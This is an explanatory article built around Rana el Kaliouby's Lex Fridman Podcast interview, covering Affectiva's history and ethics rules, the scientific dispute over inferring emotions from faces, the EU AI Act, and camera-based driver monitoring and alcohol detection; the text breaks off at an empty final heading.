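# Rana el Kaliouby on the Lex Fridman Podcast: emotion AI, social robots and cars

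## The interview, the speaker and her company's rules

Rana el Kaliouby is an Egyptian-American computer scientist who has spent her career on software that reads human expressions. In 2009 she co-founded Affectiva, a Boston company that sold such software to advertisers and carmakers. Smart Eye, a Swedish competitor, bought the company in 2021. On 21 September 2022 she was the guest on episode 322 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose host is an AI researcher known for very long interviews.

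The conversation runs for 2 hours 42 minutes, in twenty chapters. The first hour is mostly autobiography. In "AI and emotions", el Kaliouby and Fridman discuss what a face can reveal and whether people will grow attached to machines. They go on to cameras that watch drivers ("Smart Eye", "Tesla and Waymo", "Drunk driving"), then to home robots ("Robotics"). Near the end, she gives advice to founders and talks about investing. The online transcript is raw output from speech-recognition software and has no speaker names, so in a few places a reader can only guess from context which of the two is talking.

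Emotion AI is software that estimates a person's expressions or emotional state from their face, voice, words, or bodily signals such as heart rate. Researchers call the field affective computing, which is also the title of a book by Rosalind Picard, a professor at the MIT Media Lab. An opt-in rule allows a company to record or analyse people only after they have agreed, whereas an opt-out rule allows it to go ahead unless they object.

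### From Cairo to the Media Lab

El Kaliouby studied computer science at the American University in Cairo. She planned to get a PhD abroad in three or four years, then return to the university to teach. In 2020 she told Tim Ferriss, in *Rana el Kaliouby*, that she had come across Picard's book in about 1998 and ordered it from Amazon. It took about three months to arrive, and Egyptian customs held it for part of that time. Its thesis, that computers need to understand emotions the way people do, became her research topic.

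For her PhD at Cambridge, which Peter Robinson supervised, she worked on inferring mental states from facial movements. Her 2005 thesis is titled *Mind-reading machines*. Deep learning had not yet taken over the field, and she used dynamic Bayesian networks, statistical models that update an estimate of something hidden, such as whether a person is confused, as new evidence comes in. Her motive was partly personal. She was living away from her family for the first time and spending more hours with her laptop than with any human being. She told Ferriss that the laptop couldn't detect how she felt, and that the text messages she sent home on it didn't convey her feelings either.

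Towards the end of el Kaliouby's PhD, Picard came to Cambridge to speak at a conference on pattern recognition. She had a couple of hours free and emailed the lab, offering to meet students. El Kaliouby spent weeks preparing and brought a demo, and by the end of the meeting Picard had offered her a postdoc at MIT. El Kaliouby's husband ran a company in Cairo, so Picard suggested that she commute, and she travelled between Cairo and Boston for the next three or four years.

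Their first project together was for people with autism. El Kaliouby thought of it as a hearing aid for emotions. It consisted of glasses with a small outward-facing camera and software that told the wearer through an earpiece whether the other person looked interested or bored. The two applied for a grant from the US National Science Foundation, which turned them down. El Kaliouby thought that was the end of the matter, but Picard called it great news. Picard thought the reviewers loved the idea and only doubted that the two of them could build it, so she suggested that they build it, show it to the reviewers and reapply.

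A grant evidently did come, because el Kaliouby later told Ferriss what one had paid for and what it had not. Children improved while they wore the glasses. The project never got round to testing whether the improvement lasted after they took them off, and in 2020 she still did not know.

The glasses were also awkward given the rules she and Picard would later adopt. The wearer had chosen to use them, but the person in front of the camera, whose face the software was analysing, might not have agreed to this.

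### A company, then a sale

Businesses that heard about the autism work began to think of their own uses for it. El Kaliouby first thought of meeting the demand by hiring more PhD students, but Frank Moss, then the director of the Media Lab, told her that this was no longer research and that she should start a company. She says she and Picard did so in 2009, though the Computer History Museum's *Reading Your Face* gives 2010. They avoided the word "emotion" in front of Silicon Valley's mostly male investors, so they named the company Affectiva, after "affect", which means much the same.

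The Wallenberg family of Sweden, one of whom already knew Picard, invested first. Kleiner Perkins, a Californian venture capital firm, followed, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also lists the advertising group WPP among the early backers. WPP's investment fits Affectiva's first product, which measured how people react to advertisements and other video. Picard stayed as chairman and chief scientist until 2013. El Kaliouby became chief executive in 2016.

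El Kaliouby met Smart Eye's chief executive in January 2020 at CES, the consumer electronics trade show. Her company, Affectiva, competed with Smart Eye in driver monitoring, which uses a camera to judge whether a driver is attentive and awake. Smart Eye was better established with carmakers, while Affectiva had newer methods and the emotion software. After they had talked almost every day for about four months, he asked whether she would consider selling Affectiva. She usually said no to such approaches, but this time she did not. In May 2021 Smart Eye agreed to buy the company for $73.5 million, mostly in Smart Eye shares.

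El Kaliouby was Smart Eye's deputy CEO when she talked to Fridman. The exact date she left the post is unclear, but it was after 26 March 2024, when Janelle Nanos (2024) still described her as deputy CEO in *From helping people on the autism spectrum to improving driver safety*, published in The Boston Globe. The Org's directory entry, *Rana El Kaliouby*, lists her as an AI advisor to Smart Eye after her time as deputy CEO.

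She now works mainly as an investor. In 2022 she told Fridman that she and a partner, Rob May, were raising a fund for very young AI companies. She has since co-founded Blue Tulip Ventures with Gabi Zijderveld, Affectiva's former head of marketing. The firm backs what el Kaliouby calls human-centric AI, meaning AI designed to extend people's abilities and relationships rather than replace them. Since September 2024 she has also hosted a podcast, Pioneers of AI.

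### The kitchen-table rules

In the chapter "Advice for startups", Fridman asked el Kaliouby how to start a successful company. Part of her answer was to decide early what the company will not do. Emotion AI had so many possible uses that she and Picard sat at Picard's kitchen table and discussed which ones to rule out. They agreed to respect people's privacy and to work only in industries where people clearly opt in. El Kaliouby draws a third rule from this, that Affectiva does no work in security or surveillance. That rule follows reasonably well, since surveillance is of little use if it covers only people who have opted in.

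El Kaliouby spoke on the Lex Fridman Podcast of "only engaging with industries where it's clear opt-ins". Taken literally, this is a test for industries. It suits a small company because anyone on the sales team can apply it quickly, without arguing about the merits of a particular airport. But an industry can pass the test even if some of the people it films have had no choice.

Some of the uses Affectiva allowed were trivial. Smithsonian Magazine reports that its software helped shape a network sitcom, which lost two characters because viewers did not smile at them, and ran a machine that gave chocolate bars to shoppers who smiled into a camera. The same profile lists uses that el Kaliouby resisted, however lucrative: watching crowds in airports, spotting likely shoplifters and detecting lies. In 2018 she told the Associated Press, in a story that NDTV carried, that the company had shunned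 "any security, airport, even lie detection stuff". She could also imagine an authoritarian government using such software to monitor how people react to political speech and find dissenters.

By her account it was a choice and not a technical limit that kept Affectiva out of this market. Ferriss asked about microexpressions, the very brief twitches that are supposed to escape a person who is lying. El Kaliouby answered that with a fast enough camera the company's software could already detect them, and that the company did not offer this. (She was claiming to detect the twitch, which is a good deal easier than detecting the lie.)

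Affectiva turned down money because of its rules at least once. The Associated Press story opened with a CIA-backed venture capital fund that took an interest in the company. The founders thought hard about it and declined, and Axios' *Facial recognition's moral dilemma* (2018) cited the refusal as a sign of growing unease in the industry. Two years later, el Kaliouby told Ferriss that Affectiva had the chance to take almost $40 million from an intelligence agency, which she did not name, when it had almost run out of cash. The founders had no certain alternative, and refusing might have finished the company, but they refused and then raised a smaller amount from investors who shared their aims.

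The two accounts may well describe the same event, though the money comes from a fund in one and an agency in the other, and only the later account includes a figure. Both seem to come from el Kaliouby herself, so the figure deserves some caution. The offer would have equaled roughly three quarters of the total venture capital Affectiva raised, which was about $53 million. The refusal is easier to believe than the exact amount, because it matches what she told reporters over the years and what the company sold.

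Her advice to founders on raising money follows from this episode, though she did not mention it to Fridman. She advises them to choose investors who believe in the company's values, because those investors will have to stay through the bad stretches, and to choose them about as carefully as a life partner. In Affectiva's latest round, she had tried to bring in people who cared about the ethics of AI. Now an investor herself, she applies a similar test to founders. She said on Masters of Scale's *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us* that her firm asks founders a set list of questions and does not invest in those who have not thought about the ethics of their product and are not open to doing so.

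### What the rules could bind

Affectiva's rules against security work and surveillance seem to have held as long as the founders ran the company, even at a moment when breaking them would have been very tempting. Most companies can't show that their value statements have held up as well. The rules held because the people who made them also decided which money to take.

A sale can end the founders' limits, because their agreement is not a contract and a new owner can drop it without breaking any law. A seller who wants the limits to survive has to write them into the sale agreement or the licence for the technology. El Kaliouby mentions no such clause when she describes the sale. She says the two companies shared a vision of bridging the gap between humans and machines. Like-minded investors can support a refusal, as hers did, but they can't protect the limits permanently, because venture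 investors eventually have to sell their shares and lose their influence when they do.

Smart Eye has reported nothing since that plainly breaches the old rules, but they fit its business less and less well. Smart Eye's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists Affectiva's advertising business as one of three units in a research division. At the start of 2025 the company merged that team with iMotions, another of the three, according to its *Interim Report January* (2025). iMotions, which had 1,517 customers in 2024, sells a platform on which customers run their own studies, combining facial expressions with eye movements, heart rate, voice and more. Affectiva knew the purpose of a test when it tested an advertisement for a client, but with so many customers running their own studies, the company has to rely on its licence terms and on customers keeping to them.

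In January 2025 Smart Eye licensed iris recognition technology from Fingerprint Cards, another Swedish company, in a deal worth SEK 50 million, including an initial fee of SEK 23 million in shares (Smart Eye, 2025). The technology is meant to let a car recognise who is sitting in it, for personal settings and for access to sensitive services. A driver who registers an iris for this purpose has opted in about as clearly as anyone can, so the kitchen-table rules might well allow it. But software can read expressions without identifying the person, and if the same car also has iris recognition, a record of somebody's tiredness or mood could be linked to their name.

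El Kaliouby's rules are harder to apply to employees. Smart Eye sells a camera system for trucks and buses that links to the fleet operator's management software, and for 2025 it planned a feature that stores video for analysis after the drive. A bus driver whose employer installs the camera has not meaningfully opted in, even if the driver signed a form. The system could be called safety equipment or surveillance, and the rules as el Kaliouby states them do not settle which it is. The problem existed before Smart Eye bought Affectiva. In 2018, when Affectiva was still independent and its founders' rules were in place, it was already aiming its in-car product at fleet operators and ride-hailing companies.

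Even if Affectiva had always followed its rule, the rule would have bound only Affectiva. The agency it turned away could still take its $40 million to another supplier. Only legislation can bind every supplier and every later owner, and the European Union has since passed some on emotion recognition.

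## Reading emotion from faces

How strict such a law should be depends partly on what software can infer from a face. The easiest case to examine is one of Affectiva's first products, which used viewers' webcams to record their faces while they watched an advertisement or television programme, and showed the client which moments got a reaction.

### From a webcam to a curve

El Kaliouby described how the software works in *Computers can now read your emotions*, a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum. The software finds a face in the image, then locates landmarks on it, such as the corners of the mouth and the tip of the nose. Machine-learning algorithms analyse the pixels around those landmarks to classify what the face is doing.

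The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen had already catalogued visible facial movements in the Facial Action Coding System, published in 1978, which gives each movement a number. For example, 4 is a lowered brow and 12 is the pull on the lip corners that makes a smile. Each numbered movement is called a facial action, and recording one doesn't imply that the person feels any particular emotion. Human coders need long training and work through a video frame by frame, which is far too slow for thousands of viewers. Software can score every frame automatically, producing a curve for each action for each viewer. The company then averages those curves across everyone who watched.

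In an invented example, 200 people watch the same advertisement, each alone at home. Just before the joke, 10 of them are smiling, and at the joke 120 are, so the average curve jumps from 5% to 60%. People often smile for reasons of their own, but 110 of them would not start in the same second by coincidence, so the jump is a very good sign of when the joke happens. It does not show that 120 people are happy. Some may be smiling at how bad the joke is, and some of the 80 who didn't smile may have enjoyed it.

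On the Lex Fridman Podcast, el Kaliouby said that when Affectiva's product records a peak in smiling, it means people are laughing at the content, not that they are happy inside. Affectiva was at first unsure whether people watching alone would show any expression, and was surprised that they did. She ranks reading viewers' reactions among the easier problems in the field, because the content they are watching is already known. Phones made it harder, since people hold them at odd angles in dim bedrooms.

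Daniel McDuff, el Kaliouby, Jeffrey Cohn and Rosalind Picard tested the method in *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* (2015). They collected about 12,000 webcam responses, or 3.7 million frames, from 1,223 people watching 170 advertisements. Most frames showed no expression, but the averaged curves had a clear shape. Given one liked and one less-liked advertisement, a model using these curves would rank them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a change in the stated intention to buy, the figure was about 78%. A smile helped more if the brand had appeared just before it.

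Those are good results for a client choosing between two cuts of a commercial, but they are less impressive as evidence that the model can tell what a person is thinking or feeling. The model predicted viewers' questionnaire answers, not their later purchases, and its predictions were about advertisements rather than individual viewers. Three of the four researchers had founded or worked for Affectiva.

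El Kaliouby's PhD software had the more ambitious aim of inferring one person's mental state. Its dynamic Bayesian networks used signs such as head tilts and nods, along with their order and timing, so a second nod could strengthen the evidence from the first. El Kaliouby and her supervisor Peter Robinson reported in 2004 that the system chose correctly among six states 77.4% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The six states were agreeing, disagreeing, concentrating, thinking, being interested and being unsure. But the videos showed actors and came from a DVD made to teach people to recognise emotions. The 77.4% measures how often the software agreed with the label on an acted clip, which is an easier task than working out what a real person is thinking.

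### The dispute over what faces show

El Kaliouby told Fridman that expressions and inner states have "no one-to-one mapping". A person may furrow their brow because they are angry, confused or constipated. She called the assumption that a smile equals happiness very dangerous, and said Affectiva wanted to quantify objectively what shows on the face, not identify anyone's true inner state. To infer what someone feels, she would also use context, voice, gestures and perhaps physiological sensors.

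Fridman had asked her about Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and the best-known critic of the idea that faces reveal emotions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and three colleagues, from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, reviewed the research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked whether each emotion has a facial configuration that is reliable (people usually make it when they feel the emotion) and specific (they seldom make it otherwise).

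Their evidence on reliability came largely from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett told The Verge that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they often scowl when they are not angry.

Nobody has a good overall figure for how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion it supposedly shows. Barrett and colleagues found that most published studies do not report this rate, though for anyone selling software it matters more than how often the emotion produces the expression. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera watches 1,000 people, 50 of whom are angry. If 30% of the angry people scowl, that is 15 scowls. If 10% of the other 950 scowl, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes,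 that is another 95. A system that detected every scowl perfectly and reported anger each time would be wrong in about 86% of those reports.

Posed faces also vary, even among professional actors. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that volunteers had rated for 13 kinds of emotion. The actors showed the same emotion in many different ways, and only their expressions of fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately consistent. According to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, 842 people then judged the faces alone, while 845 others saw each face with its scenario. People read the faces differently when they knew the scenario.

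El Kaliouby told Fridman she agreed with a lot of Barrett's criticism. She said she had not subscribed to basic emotion theory even during her PhD, and she thought Barrett's remedy was much the same as hers, which was to use more context and more channels. Their agreement settles less than it seems to, because Barrett's opponents also reject a one-to-one mapping between emotions and facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues quote two of them, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, denying it in nearly the same words that el Kaliouby used. Modern basic emotion theory holds that each emotion has a typical face and that real faces vary around it. Barrett thinks the variation is normal and that there is no typical face underneath. The essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* concludes that she and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attack, but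 disagree with each other much less than they suppose.

The best evidence for shared expressions is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), in which Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues ran a neural network over about six million videos from 144 countries. They checked which expressions went with which situations, such as weddings, sport or fireworks, and found that the associations were about 70% the same across twelve regions. This is hard to explain if expressions are local convention, and no laboratory study comes near it in scale. But the study matched expressions to situations without asking the people in the videos how they felt, and the network had learned its labels from human raters, so it reproduces what raters see in a face.

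Barrett discussed the role of machine learning again in 2026. Katya Poltorak explained in Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) that scientists had hoped AI would end a century of argument over how to classify emotions, but it has not. According to the same article, a program in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These percentages had to add up to 100 across categories that the programmers chose, so they depend on that choice as well as on the painting.

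In earlier work from her group, *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) analysed measurements of the brain, the body and reported experience, once with emotion labels and once without. Without labels, the algorithms found different groupings. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025), also from her group, reanalysed brain data on 34 emotion categories with fewer starting assumptions and did not find the patterns originally reported. A classifier's accuracy may therefore show only that it has learned the labels someone chose. Barrett (2017) compared the pattern a classifier learns for anger to the average American family of 3.14 people, a correct summary that doesn't describe any actual family.

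In April 2026 Barrett and the neuroscientist Earl Miller published a broader theory of how the brain forms categories. *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (Downes, 2026) quotes Quanta Magazine's account of the theory, in which emotion categories resemble "action plans" that the nervous system makes to prepare the body for what it expects next. If that is right, anger before a fight and anger in a budget meeting prepare the body for different things, and there is no reason to expect the same face. The theory is new, but the 2019 figures are enough to make the case against reading anger from a scowl. They also show that faces carry some information, since for most of the six emotions people made the expected face more often than chance would predict.

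### "We only measure the face"

El Kaliouby's modest description fits the smile curve but not the way she and others promoted the technology. In the 2017 article, she wrote that combinations of facial expressions "are then mapped to emotions", the step she later told Fridman was so hazardous. She said machines needed to "sense human emotions" and adapt to them. Her examples included software that would detect whether a student was frustrated or bored, and a game that grew harder as the player showed distress. Barrett and colleagues named Microsoft and Affectiva as companies that claimed to detect emotions from facial expressions.

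El Kaliouby may well have held the careful view all along, and a marketing article needn't be as precise as a technical specification. But a customer who buys "Emotion AI" will reasonably think that it detects emotions. The 2017 article reports that women in France smile 40% more than men, which is a count of facial actions. It then reports that Egyptians "show more positive emotion", and a reader can't tell whether this is the same kind of count or a claim about feelings.

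### How accurate, and for whom

Scoring a facial movement is easier than naming an emotion. Barrett and colleagues report that software agreed with expert coders on facial actions more than 90% of the time when the faces were posed, well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 contest on everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. That figure overstates the software's ability, because most actions are absent from most faces and a program gets credit each time it correctly marks one absent. On a stricter measure, which runs from zero to one and counts both false alarms and misses, the software scored below 0.65. These contest results are nine years old, and the software may have improved since.

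In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (2020), Damien Dupré and colleagues ran eight products, including Affectiva's, on 937 videos of people showing one of six emotions, some posed and some spontaneous. The products chose the intended emotion between 48% and 62% of the time, and human observers did so about 73% of the time. The best two products came close to the human observers on posed faces, but all eight did worse on spontaneous ones, which a camera in a shop or a car would mostly record. Even the human score measures only agreement with a label, since the researchers could not check what each person in a spontaneous clip had felt.

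The errors also affect some groups more than others. For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran two products on 400 official photographs of professional basketball players. Face++, a Chinese system, rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's rated them as more contemptuous when the expression was ambiguous. Rhue did not test Affectiva's software, and the company had collected 5.2 million faces from 75 countries. Such variety helps software find and track unfamiliar faces, but it can't correct the labels if the people who supplied them were quicker to see anger in a Black face. Noura Howell, who studies emotion AI at Georgia Tech, says that such systems have already shaped decisions in education, mental health, public safety and hiring, where a small systematic error can lose somebody a job.

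Multimodal software, el Kaliouby's preferred remedy, has become much easier to build because general-purpose AI models now accept images and sound as well as text. Benjamin Nelson and colleagues (2025) showed three such models a standard set of photographs of actors. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 roughly matched human observers without special training for the task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did less well. The models often mistook fear for surprise. All three are now several generations old. Current models very probably do better, but higher scores on acted photographs would not answer Barrett's objection.

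Adding a heart-rate or skin sensor does not automatically provide an objective check on the face. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily pattern that reliably marks one emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Context helps more. El Kaliouby gave the example of a driver whose eyes are closing and whose head is nodding. Inferring sleepiness is fairly safe there because it is a physical state and the situation rules out most other explanations. Telling software that a man is at a funeral will likewise improve its guess about his expression. But it could make much the same guess with the camera off, so a fair test of a multimodal system has to measure how much the facial data adds.

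### The 90% figure

To support the case for reading faces, el Kaliouby told Fridman that most communication is nonverbal, and then that "90% of how we communicate is your facial expressions". In her 2026 conversation for Masters of Scale, she said that words account for 7% of communication and that facial expressions, vocal intonation, gestures and posture make up the other 93%.

The numbers come from two small experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967. In one, listeners heard single words, such as "thanks" or "terrible", in a tone that might contradict the word. In the other, participants heard the word "maybe" in different tones while looking at photographs of different facial expressions. They judged how much the speaker liked the person addressed. Mehrabian combined the results into a formula with weights of 7% for the words, 38% for the voice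 and 55% for the face.

Even on Mehrabian's figures, the face gets 55%, not 90%, and neither experiment measured gestures or posture. The larger error is applying his formula to communication in general. Mehrabian has said that it applies only when people are talking about their feelings or attitudes, above all like and dislike. His experiments show that when someone says "thanks" in a disgusted voice, listeners trust the tone over the word. They don't establish what share of all communication is nonverbal, and probably no such share exists. A reader can follow nearly all of the transcript of el Kaliouby's conversation with Fridman, though it has no faces, voices or speaker names. Her weaker claim, that AI which handles only words misses something important, is reasonable and doesn't depend on the 90% figure.

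### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as data about the face or voice. The Act's introductory text excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that only detects a drowsy driver falls outside the definition. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression such as a smile, unless the system uses the expression to infer an emotion.

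The difference between measuring facial expressions and inferring emotions therefore matters legally. There is a good argument that a product that reports "60% of viewers smiled here" is not emotion recognition. The product el Kaliouby described in 2017 clearly is, because it mapped expressions to emotions.

The Act's introductory text refers to serious concerns about the science and lists three shortcomings of these systems: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues listed the same three in the same order in 2019, and although the drafters don't name them, the resemblance is too close to be an accident.

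Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, so it is subject to requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements make up most of the safeguards for permitted uses. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

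The ban differs from an opt-in rule mainly in what consent can do. Under Affectiva's rule, agreement makes the analysis acceptable. Under the ban, an employee's signature changes nothing, because a person who depends on an employer for wages, or on a school for grades, can't easily refuse. An app that watches a pupil's face for frustration could satisfy an opt-in rule if the family agreed to it. In an EU school it would now be illegal without a medical or safety reason. (In 2017 el Kaliouby asked for less than opt-in anyway, writing that people should have "the option to opt out or turn off" the sensing.)

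In other settings, the founders' rule is stricter than the AI Act. Affectiva refused to monitor airport crowds because travellers have not agreed to it. The Act's ban on emotion recognition does not cover passengers, so another supplier could offer an airport such a system if it complied with data-protection law and, from December 2027, with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

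## Cameras inside cars

Smart Eye's main business is driver monitoring. Spotting a tired or distracted driver is usually simpler than reading an emotion, and it avoids most of the doubts about inferring feelings from faces.

### From eyelids to a warning

A small camera on or near the steering column films the driver's face, usually under infrared light so that it also works at night. In each frame, the software finds the face, then estimates which way the head is turned, then where the eyes are pointing and how far the lids are open. *Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms*, a 2016 review, already described commercial eye trackers that took such measurements up to 120 times a second.

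Every driver blinks and glances at the mirrors, so a single frame is of little use and the software adds up its measurements over time. To detect distraction, it divides the driver's surroundings into areas such as the road, the mirrors and the lap, and times how long the driver looks away from the road. A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are at least 80% closed. A driver whose eyes were that far closed for 9 of the last 60 seconds would score 15%. The software also counts slow blinks and a nodding head, and the car sounds a warning when the total crosses a threshold set by engineers. Lowering the threshold detects more tired drivers but also gives alert drivers more false warnings. The system usually misses a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

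A camera on the steering column captures little besides the driver. El Kaliouby said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Smart Eye had bought Affectiva to expand beyond monitoring the driver, and that the two companies were working with carmakers to move the camera to the rear-view mirror. From there it covers the whole cabin, which makes interior sensing possible. The software can count the people in the car and detect whether they are eating, drinking or smoking.

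A camera in the mirror can also detect a baby left in a car seat after the parents have walked away, and the car can text them. El Kaliouby called this an easy computer vision problem. That is true when the baby is in plain view, but a blanket or the shell of a rear-facing seat can block the camera's view. Radar that detects breathing would probably work better in those cases.

### How the software gets into a car

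El Kaliouby told Fridman that carmakers are hard to win as customers, but they stay. Once a supplier's software is designed into a model, it remains there for five to seven years, and the supplier earns a royalty on every car. She was frustrated that carmakers often ask suppliers to freeze their code two years before the car goes on sale. On those figures, a car built at the end of a seven-year run could leave the factory with nine-year-old software, unless the carmaker updates it remotely, as Tesla does.

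A recent order fits her description. In February 2026, Construction Equipment Guide's *The Day is Coming When Managers Will Detect Alcohol Impairment* reported that a Japanese carmaker had chosen Smart Eye's driver monitoring, with alcohol detection, for two models that go into production in 2028. Smart Eye expects about SEK 50 million from the models over their lifetime. Its driver monitoring software was already in more than two million cars, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric driver monitoring trend presents opportunities for Smart Eye, trinamiX*.

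### Sharing the driving

Many new cars can keep to a lane and control their own speed while the driver supervises, an arrangement known as partial automation. El Kaliouby argued that these cars need driver monitoring because control passes back and forth between the car and the driver, so the two have to be "on the same page". Before the car returns control, it needs to detect whether the driver is asleep. If the driver is too tired, she said, the car could determine that it is the better driver and take over.

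Her first point is sound, but in her second she expects too much of partial automation. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist have trouble with many common road features and are not designed to replace the driver, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. If such a car took over from a sleeping driver, it might need that driver again at the next roadworks. It could try to wake the driver, or slow down and stop. The handover also depends on the driver understanding what the car can do, and a camera doesn't help with that.

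Fridman agreed that Tesla should have had driver sensing from the start, and said he had long disagreed with Elon Musk about it. But he added that he had expected people to become hopelessly distracted when sharing the driving with the car, and they had instead handled it well, perhaps because their lives depended on it. He had studied this at MIT, and in 2019 he and his colleagues reported that Tesla owners used Autopilot for about 35% of their miles and generally stayed ready to take over.

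Later experiments are less reassuring. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two, both carried out with MIT's AgeLab. In one, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software during the study, so the researchers split the volunteers into three groups. Two groups grew more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. An earlier IIHS study of Pilot Assist found that, after a month, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

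In the other experiment, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time Autopilot checked attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations to a more serious alert fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder and how to stop it by nudging the wheel. They also looked away from the road around the alerts more often than they had at first.

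So Fridman was right that drivers adapt, but much of what these drivers learned was how to satisfy the sensor. Twelve thousand miles is far too little driving to show whether this made them more likely to crash. The results support el Kaliouby's case against relying on the steering wheel to check attention, but they are weaker evidence for using cameras, because neither experiment tested a camera-based system.

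In 2021 Tesla began using the camera above the rearview mirror to check drivers' attention, and its more advanced driver assistance now depends mainly on that camera. But the camera doesn't determine how strict the system is. In December 2025 Musk said that drivers using the latest version could text, depending on the traffic around them.

El Kaliouby's argument changes for fully automated cars, which have no driver to keep awake. A human driver also looks after the passengers, she said, and without one the car has to notice when somebody is bored, frightened or having a heart attack. The heart attack is by far her strongest example, because there may be nobody else in the car to call for help. In 2022 neither she nor Fridman thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, did anything sophisticated inside the cabin. Waymo says it uses its cabin cameras to check that cars are clean, find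 lost property, enforce its rules and help in an emergency, none of which requires estimating anyone's mood.

### Detecting drink

Drunkenness is harder for the camera to detect than tiredness, and detecting it matters far more. In 2023, crashes involving a driver over the usual US limit, a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%, killed 12,429 people in the United States, about 30% of all road deaths. These figures come from *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by NHTSA, the country's road-safety regulator.

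El Kaliouby told Fridman that the biggest difficulty was data. Smart Eye worked with VTI, Sweden's road and transport research institute, which had volunteers drive on a closed track with a safety driver as they became progressively drunk. Smart Eye and VTI needed special government permission because driving drunk is illegal in Sweden even on a closed track, according to Smart Eye's *Fit to drive 5 key insights into the state of intoxicated driving*. Some of the volunteers were also tired, according to Smart Eye's *How We Study What Driver Intoxication Really Looks Like* (2025), which helps because a drunk driver late at night is often tired too.

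Smart Eye now offers an alcohol detector. It uses the same camera and processor as the company's distraction and drowsiness monitoring, according to Smart Eye (2025), so a car that already has those features should need no extra hardware. The company does not seem to have published the detector's accuracy.

Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested a similar driver-monitoring camera in *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment*. They had 36 adults drive a simulator sober and at four levels of breath alcohol, from 0.055 to 0.100, and compared the camera with police officers who watched videos of the same people. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen driver over a given limit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen driver under it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a limit of 0.05, the camera and the officers both reached 0.75.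 At 0.08, the camera reached 0.63 and the officers 0.64.

The drop at the higher limit makes sense, because the 0.08 task includes telling a driver at 0.085 from one at 0.070, whose faces would hardly differ, while the 0.05 task is mostly to tell sober people from people who have been drinking. Experiments with a real car on a test track, which used vehicle data as well as a camera, did somewhat better, scoring about 0.80 for the 0.05 limit.

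El Kaliouby had argued that people can tell how drunk somebody is, so technology should be able to as well. The camera did match the officers, but the officers weren't very good. (They had only video, without the smell of drink or a conversation at the car window.)

Drunkenness is hard to identify from a driver's eyes. *The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance* found that a narrower eye opening was particularly sensitive to alcohol, but tiredness narrows the eyes too. Drinkers also stared at the road ahead more, which an ordinary distraction detector would score as good behaviour. Models that allowed for differences between drivers did better, so a car that has learned its owner's sober habits should have an advantage over a rental car, though it has to keep a record of how its owner's eyes behave.

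Weaving within the lane is a more familiar sign of drinking, but it is little use when the car is steering. Tivesten, Broo and Ljung Aust, who work on safety at Volvo Cars, argue that a detector has to work in manual, assisted and autonomous driving.

Smart Eye is selling alcohol detection anyway, and launched it in June 2025 as part of a system for commercial vehicles, which it called the first driver monitoring system to detect alcohol impairment (Smart Eye, 2025). In February 2026 the company bought Sightic, a competitor that detects alcohol and drugs from the eyes. Biometric Update's *Smart Eye buys competitor Sightic to expand its driver monitoring system* reported that a combined product could be ready for production that year. Also in February 2026, NHTSA told Congress that it knew of no technology with a claimed accuracy close to what a rule for all cars would need.

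### What should the car do?

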